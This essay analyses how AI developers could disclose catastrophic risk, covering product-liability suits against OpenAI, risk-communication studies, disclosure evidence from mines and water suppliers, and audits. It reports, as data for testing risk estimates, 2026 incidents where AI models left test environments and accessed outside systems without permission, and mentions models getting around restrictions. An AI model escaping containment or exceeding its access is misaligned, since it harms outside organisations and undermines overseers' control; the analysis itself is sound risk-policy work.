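US product liability law generally requires a manufacturer to warn about foreseeable risks if a reasonable warning would reduce them and the product isn't reasonably safe without one. A plaintiff usually has to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury, although some states presume that people would have followed it. Plaintiffs can claim negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care, or strict liability, which depends mainly on the condition of the product.

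The claim is easiest to make when the victim used the product. Zane Shamblin, who was 23, killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in his case allege that OpenAI knew the chatbot's humanlike design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. They can argue that a clear warning might have led him to seek help elsewhere.

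A failure-to-warn claim is harder to make for a bystander. Tiru Chabba was at Florida State University for work meetings in 2025 when a gunman killed him. His family's claims against OpenAI include failure to warn, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University*. State authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where he could find the most victims, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. A warning inside ChatGPT would not have reached Chabba, and the gunman would have had no reason to heed it.

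A duty to alert someone who could intervene would suit such cases better. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which may mean warning the victim or the police. Extending that duty to AI developers would require courts to decide how closely a company must watch its users' conversations.

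### Florida's suit and OpenAI's answer

*Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* (Gold, 2026) reports that on June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. One of the ten counts is strict liability for failure to warn. Florida alleges that OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that it could cause addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. The state also argues that OpenAI had to warn about the dangers of unintended uses. It seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, so 100,000 such violations could cost OpenAI $1 billion.

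Catastrophic risk appears in a different count, on defective design. Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman released ChatGPT despite knowing that it could cause harm including, "according to them", the extinction of humanity. The state also quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. Florida uses these public statements as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, and does not credit them as warnings.

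The state also argues that neither consumers nor "innocent bystanders" can reasonably avoid the harm, because OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about it. That reasoning is plausible for a teenager deciding whether to trust a chatbot's advice, but reading everything OpenAI had published would not have made a bystander at the university any safer.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. According to Gold, its spokesperson said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage violence. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk has a similar exception for publicly available information, so this defense could matter in much larger cases. In response to the claims about children, OpenAI cites its parental controls and a tool that predicts users' ages.

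OpenAI has made its legal arguments more fully in separate federal suits by victims of the shooting. It contends that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 25, in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, that OpenAI had again asked the court to dismiss the claims after the plaintiffs amended them.

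If courts agree that ChatGPT isn't a product, the strict liability claims will fail, though negligence claims could survive. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

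Florida's own case stalled over which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, arguing that a claim about children's privacy depends on federal law, and the state asked the judge to send it back (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as*). On September 28 the attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). He wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). Such an order would protect bystanders far more than a warning could.

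### How people read small probabilities

In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a larger test of the climate panel's probability terms, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers' estimates tended towards 50%, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term raised the share of answers within the panel's definitions from roughly a quarter to roughly 40%. A developer that described a 1-in-1,000 risk only as "very low" could therefore alarm some readers more than if it gave the number.

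Readers can also misjudge risks that are stated as numbers. Kimihiko Yamagishi reported in 1997 that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 of every 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Developers can reduce this problem by using the same denominator in every notice.

Stating a risk as a frequency can also have a stronger effect than stating it as a percentage. In a study published in 2000, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those who read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

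The period over which a risk is stated also affects how people respond. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Slovic and two colleagues told some people that the chance of dying on a car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others that it was about 1 in 100 over a lifetime of driving. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to use seat belts more, compared with 10% of the single-trip group. Compulsory protection was supported by 78% of the lifetime group and 54% of the single-trip group. AI developers can't reliably state a lifetime risk, because nobody knows whether the models of 2040 will carry the same annual risk as today's.

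Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments in 2020 that tested how 5,780 people responded to uncertainty about facts such as unemployment and migration figures. Numerical ranges made the figures seem less certain but only slightly reduced trust in the numbers and their source. Verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. The ranges were narrow, however. A 20-fold range for a disaster that has never happened could reduce trust further, and developers might worry that it would make them look ignorant.

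Research on AI itself has focused on wrong answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated how accurate language models' answers were, and that the gap narrowed when the wording of an answer reflected the model's own confidence. A permanent notice under the chat box can't reflect that confidence, because it is the same for every answer.

### A usable warning

A business customer can't tell what might happen, or what to do about it, from a vague notice such as "Advanced AI may pose serious risks to society. Please use it responsibly." A more usable version might read as follows (all numbers are invented).

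> We estimate a chance of between 1 and 20 in 10,000 that attackers will use this model to shut down a national payment system for at least a week in 2027. We assume that nobody steals the model's weights. If someone did, the chance could exceed 100 in 10,000. Limiting what your AI agents can access will help protect your own accounts, but it won't prevent this attack. You may want to keep a second way to pay suppliers and check whether your insurance covers a long outage. If you think the risk is too high, you can tell your elected representatives. We explain the estimate, and how much of the damage we could pay for, in our risk report.

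A customer could compare this estimate with a rival's of 1 to 5 in 10,000, as long as both developers defined the attack the same way. She could also see that theft of the model's weights would raise the top of the range at least fivefold, and ask how well the developer protects them. A real notice might need a wider range, since forecasters disagree about biological catastrophes by far more than this range allows.

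### Alarm, fatigue and advertising

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk from AI increased concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whether that added concern is excessive depends on the size of the risk, so it is a weak reason for withholding an estimate.

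A better objection is that frequent warnings would tire users and teach them to ignore later ones. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. People evidently heed some warnings, but a notice about epidemics at the start of every chat would give them nothing to do except close it. They might then close the next notice just as quickly, even if they were supposed to decide whether an agent should have access to their savings.

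Critics also suspect developers of using warnings as advertising, because a model that could shut down a payment system sounds powerful. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in 2019, when it held back the full GPT-2 model over fears of misuse. Required wording would leave less room for boasting, especially if developers also had to state how well their safeguards work and how much of the damage they couldn't pay for.

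The strongest argument for telling people about a risk is that they bear it, even if they cannot reduce it alone. The US Congress accepted a version of this argument in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Congress gave communities a right to information about hazardous chemicals at nearby plants, although most residents were not the plants' customers and many could not easily move.

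Many people exposed to an AI catastrophe will never use a chatbot, so a notice inside the product would not reach them. Developers could instead publish their notices about catastrophic risk in a public register, in the same format for every company, and link to it from their products. They could then interrupt users only for decisions that affect their own risk, such as giving an agent access to a bank account.

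## Whether disclosure reduces risk, and how it can be checked

A public register of catastrophic risks would make people safer only if it changed how someone acted, whether an investor, an insurer, an official, a customer or one of the developer's own managers.

| Route | How it could lower risk | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital | Investors pay less for shares in a careless developer | Losses that would hurt shareholders, and figures they can compare |
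| Insurance pricing | Safer developers pay lower premiums | Insurers with enough at stake to check the figures |
| Regulatory action | Officials demand safeguards or delay a release | Legal power, and staff who understand the estimate |
| Reputation | Customers and employees leave a careless developer | A safer developer to go to, and a way to recognize it |
| Managers' attention | Managers find a danger while preparing the report and fix it | A measurement they wouldn't otherwise have made |

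Managers can act on what they learn even if nobody else reads the report. The other routes depend on an outsider who understands the figures and can penalize carelessness, and the penalty may be small. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $300 million and, after reading the developer's report, lowers its estimate of the annual chance of paying the full amount from 1% to 0.5%. Its expected payout falls by $1.5 million a year. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, it would be negligible for a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion.

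### Evidence from mines and water suppliers

In April 2010 an accident at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The federal mine safety agency had been publishing these records on its website since 2000, so the law put existing information in front of more people.

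*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these filings with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally. The working-paper version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), covered 151 registered companies. Citations for safety violations fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

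The researchers found little sign that public anger after the disaster had put more pressure on the registered companies than on the others. The two groups had followed similar trends from 2000 until the law passed, and they had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that also came after fatal accidents.

Investors probably account for part of the effect. When a company filed a notice that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%. The same fall would cost shareholders in a $1.5 trillion AI developer about $6 billion. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a danger order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the agency's website. An AI developer that moved its incident figures from a technical report to its annual report might therefore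 face more pressure from investors, even if it revealed nothing new.

Water customers have less power than investors because they usually can't switch suppliers. In 1996 Congress ordered US water suppliers to tell customers each year about any violations of drinking water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) tracked 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that those required to mail reports reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, their summary of the research, reports that serious health violations fell by 40% to 57%. Violations were frequent before the rule, with large suppliers averaging about one every two years.

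A national study found a similar effect but cast doubt on the original explanation. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) matched suppliers with similar ones that faced weaker disclosure rules, using data from 1990 to 2001. Health violations fell by about 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years. Requiring suppliers to publish a report had more effect than requiring them to mail it.

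Bennear and Olmstead originally suspected political pressure. They thought suppliers were unlikely to learn from the reports, because suppliers already had to send the same data to the state. But in the national study, suppliers responded similarly whatever their customers' income, race or politics, which is hard to explain if pressure from customers was the cause. Baker and colleagues now think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned from preparing the reports and improved their processes, although their study had no data on those processes. If they are right, making developers estimate their losses could reduce risk even if only a regulator saw the estimates.

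The water data have gaps. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on only 76% of health violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and earlier research found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid detecting violations. The Transparency Policy Project says the reports themselves had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use.

### Why catastrophes are harder to study

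Researchers can count injuries and water violations to test whether disclosure reduces them, but AI catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose disclosure reduced catastrophes by 13%, the same as the fall in mining injuries. Researchers comparing developers that disclosed with developers that didn't would need about 425 catastrophes in the second group before the difference became statistically significant. If that group had one every 50 years, the study would take about 21,000 years.

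Managers also learn faster from frequent harms. A water supplier that changes its treatment process can see the result in its next samples, while a developer that adds a safeguard against epidemics may never find out whether it worked. The studies therefore give stronger support for disclosing near misses and safeguard failures than for disclosing a 1-in-1,000-year loss.

Even frequent measurements can mislead if companies improve only what they report. Baker and colleagues looked for evidence that suppliers had reduced bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can create by-products that may cause cancer, and found none. A developer could do something similar by running fewer difficult tests, so that it had fewer failures to report without making the model any safer.

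### The case that mandated disclosure fails

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider make the broadest attack on disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois, reviewed studies of their effects in areas such as lending and medicine, and concluded that disclosure laws regularly fail. For a law to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and people have to read them, understand them and act on them. If each step had a 70% chance of success, all five would succeed only 17% of the time.

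People are also less likely to read a warning when it comes with many others. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives the example of a mortgage form designed by a US consumer agency. The form did well in laboratory tests, but borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they complete a purchase, and nobody could read them all.

*Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Mines and water suppliers are good examples, because safety improved there without millions of people having to read a document and make a better choice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize standard information meant to help individuals decide, so their argument is persuasive against a notice under a chat box but less so against a report for insurers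 and regulators.

Experience with factory pollution casts doubt on their further claim that expert intermediaries, who digest information for everyone else, don't need disclosure laws. US factories must report their toxic emissions, and the group Environmental Defense used the data to rank factories on a website called Scorecard. The site drew more than half a million page views a month, according to EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000), while a site with the raw data drew 240,000 searches a year. Environmental Defense made the data easier to use, but it needed the law to get them. Analysts of AI developers are in the same position, because they can't learn how well a developer protects a model's weights by chatting with the model.

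### When the information is dangerous

An information hazard arises when publishing true information helps someone cause harm. A developer that describes its most damaging attack scenario and the safeguards that failed to stop it could give attackers a plan.

A small increase in misuse could outweigh a reduction in failures. Suppose failures and misuse each account for half of a model's expected losses, and disclosure reduces failures by 13%. A 13% rise in misuse would cancel the benefit. If misuse accounted for 80% of expected losses, a rise of just over 3% would cancel it.

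Congress faced this problem with chemical plants. After the Bhopal disaster and several large US accidents, it required high-risk plants to estimate how far a worst-case release could spread and how many people it could reach, but not how likely it was. EPA planned to put the results online, but critics warned that terrorists could search them for targets. In August 1999 Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which blocked freedom-of-information requests for the scenarios. It also ordered the government to assess the terrorism risk of posting them and the safety benefit of disclosing them.

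EPA expected disclosure to reduce accidents significantly but said it could not measure by how much. Its main evidence was that factories' reported toxic emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988, while industrial production had risen by 28%. EPA acknowledged that other factors probably contributed to the decline. It was also assessing its own program without a comparison group, so this evidence is much weaker than the mining study's.

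The government chose tiered access in the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000). The table combines the 1999 law with the current rule, as it appears in eCFR's *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* as of August 2026.

| Who | Access |
|---|---|
| Anyone online | Modeling inputs such as wind speed, and whether an address might be in a danger zone |
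| Anyone with government photo ID | Paper copies for up to 10 plants a month, in a reading room |
| People who live or work nearby | Paper copies for the plants that could affect their area |
| State and local officials | The scenarios, for official use |
| Approved researchers | The scenarios and plant names, which they may not pass on |

AI developers could divide their disclosures in a similar way. The public would see the range of losses, the tail index, the insurance limit and the assets available for claims, none of which would help an attacker. Approved researchers would also see how testers measured safeguards, and only regulators and insurers with secure systems would see the details of an attack. A developer could then cite information hazards to justify withholding a jailbreak, but could not use them to justify withholding its balance sheet.

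Restricted access does have drawbacks. EPA found that many local officials avoided obtaining the scenarios because they feared penalties for accidental disclosure, although the law punished only willful disclosure. About 3,200 local committees held paper files on hazardous chemicals, but together they received only about 3,500 requests a year, or roughly one each. Reading rooms might work for researchers and insurers, but the public would learn very little from them.

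Tiers also need public rules about who sees what. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House planned to share its framework for vetting frontier models only with selected companies. It may be sensible to keep some of the tests secret, but if the rules are secret too, outsiders can't judge whether passing the tests means much.

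### Lawsuits, flattering assumptions and false comfort

Tiered access would not stop victims from using a developer's estimates against it. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer estimates that there is a 0.1% annual chance of a $500 billion loss, and that a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $250 million a year. If the developer rejected it and the disaster happened, victims could use the developer's arithmetic to show negligence.

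Keeping the estimate private would offer limited protection, because courts and agencies can demand internal documents. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission to do so in its investigation of AI companies (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A new federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to these companies. Its report is due around the start of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to make the estimate. The developer would then lose the chance to learn from it, which may be the main benefit of making one.

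Congress addressed a similar problem with dangerous roads. States must identify hazardous sites to receive certain federal money, and Congress barred accident victims from using those surveys in lawsuits. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) but read it to let victims use records that other agencies had collected for other purposes. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's loss estimate out of lawsuits while letting victims use its incident records and test results. Victims would still lose some useful evidence, so the rule would be hard to justify unless developers had to produce an honest estimate in return.

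Developers would also be tempted to choose flattering assumptions, such as a high tail index that no available data could prove wrong. They could be tempted to report test results selectively too. Suppose attackers get past a safeguard 10% of the time, and a developer measures this with 50 attempts. If it repeats the test five times, there is a 45% chance that at least one test will show a rate of 4% or lower. Publishing only that result would make the rate look less than half as high as it is, even though the published number was accurate. Developers could prevent this by announcing the test in advance and publishing every run.

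Disclosure can make people less careful. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported in 2005, advisers earned more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict of interest exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not fully correct for the exaggeration. A developer might similarly feel entitled to take a risk because it had warned everyone.

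Legislators can make the same mistake by accepting disclosure in place of precautions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure laws drive out better regulation, and the chemical program offers some evidence for this. In 1996, EPA chose to require few new accident-prevention measures, partly because it expected public scenarios to pressure plants. For many plants already covered by other safety rules, the public plan and its scenarios were the only significant new requirement. Three years later, Congress restricted public access to the scenarios, which removed much of that pressure, and added no new precaution to replace it.

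### Audits and evaluators

Independent auditors could catch some of these problems before a disaster. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which the California and New York laws do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports. It requires an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns, which could reveal false assumptions sooner than an annual audit.

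The audit requirement is binding but has not begun. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

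Lawyers describe the scope of the audit slightly differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) refers to the section on safety frameworks. On either reading, a developer could pass the audit with a poor estimate of its losses. If its framework promised monthly tests of a safeguard, the auditor would check that the tests took place, but the law would not necessarily require the auditor to assess whether a tail index of 2 was reasonable.

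An audit of the loss estimate would take more work. The auditor would trace each input to its source, repeat a sample of the tests with its own attacks, and recalculate the loss with less favorable assumptions. The auditor could not confirm the true tail index, but could report if the developer had considered three values and published the most favorable one.

Who chooses and pays auditors can affect how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Illinois screens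 auditors for conflicts of interest, but AI developers still hire them.

The version of California's AB 1405 that the Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. This register would help developers and officials avoid bad auditors, but it would not by itself make developers hire an auditor.

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, could watch tests as they run, ask for repeats and notice results left out of the published report. An annual auditor usually arrives after the tests are over. But embedded evaluators may start to see things as their hosts do. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners working inside large banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and a 2009 review led by David Beim found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators and letting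 them publish without the developer's approval would reduce this risk. Illinois requires an annual auditor but not an embedded evaluator, so any developer that admitted one would do so voluntarily.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary checks too. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. These commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

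The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for what they must test, provides no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. The companies will develop standards among themselves, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no single testing method. Two developers could therefore both announce a clean audit even if one auditor had spent months attacking the safeguards and the other had only interviewed staff.

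### Changes between reports

Readers can check some assumptions without an auditor if each report explains how it differs from the last. Suppose a developer reports a 1-in-1,000-year loss of $20 billion two years in a row, using the Pareto example with a tail index of 1. The number of attackers has doubled, which would raise the loss to $40 billion, but the developer assumes that a new safeguard stops half of them. The reported loss stays the same, but it now depends on that safeguard. If the safeguard stopped only a quarter of the attackers, the loss would be $30 billion.

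US insurers' annual statements show how their estimates of claims for each of the past ten years have changed, so readers can see whether a company habitually starts too low. An AI developer could publish a similar record of changes to its assumptions about attackers, safeguards and containment. Readers would learn little from the first edition, but after several years they could see whether every revision favored the developer.

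### What the 2026 incidents can test

A long period without a catastrophe would barely test a developer's estimate. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a catastrophe happens once in 100 years or once in 1,000 years. After ten years without one, she should raise her probability for the lower rate only from 50% to 52%. Near misses are more useful because they test individual steps on the way to a catastrophe.

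In 2026, AI agents reached computer systems outside their developers' test environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. A loss estimate for this kind of failure depends on how often an agent tries to leave its test environment, how often it succeeds, what it reaches and how much damage it does there. The incidents provide evidence about escapes and access, but little evidence about how large the losses from a future escape could be.

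Four incidents could show that a published assumption was badly wrong. If a developer assumed that one test run in a million would reach an outside system, and carried out 100,000 runs in a year, it would expect 0.1 incidents. If the runs were independent, the chance of four or more incidents would be about 1 in 260,000, so the assumption would almost certainly be false. But if one faulty setting had caused all four, they would count as a single event, and the chance of at least one such event would be nearly 10%. The developer would then have to explain why it had treated the runs as independent.

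Revising the assumption also requires judgment about how much weight to give the old estimate. Four incidents in 100,000 runs is a rate of 1 in 25,000. If a developer gave its old estimate of 1 in a million as much weight as a million test runs, its new estimate would be about 1 in 220,000. If it gave the old estimate the weight of only 100,000 runs, the new estimate would be about 1 in 49,000. Publishing the weight would let readers see how reluctant the developer was to change its estimate.

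Real disclosures before the incidents were too vague for this test. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report relied partly on monitoring and security, but it rated the risk only as "very low" and covered an earlier model, so escapes by later models could not strictly prove the rating wrong, however many there were. Trout anticipated this type of event with an example of a model escaping during testing, but gave no frequency to check.

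The visible change in Anthropic's disclosures is mainly in how they describe risk. Its prospectus described models getting around restrictions, which was more concrete than a general argument that safeguards would hold. But it didn't give the number of tests, so investors couldn't compare old and new failure rates. Meta and OpenAI also acknowledged that their models had gone beyond the test environment, but acknowledging an incident is different from publishing a revised estimate of how often it will happen again.

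A useful revision would include the old assumption, the number of test runs, the number of escapes, the new assumption and the effect on the estimated loss. It would also explain how the developer looks for escapes, because a developer that reports no escapes may have better containment than its rivals, or it may have run fewer tests and checked its logs less carefully.
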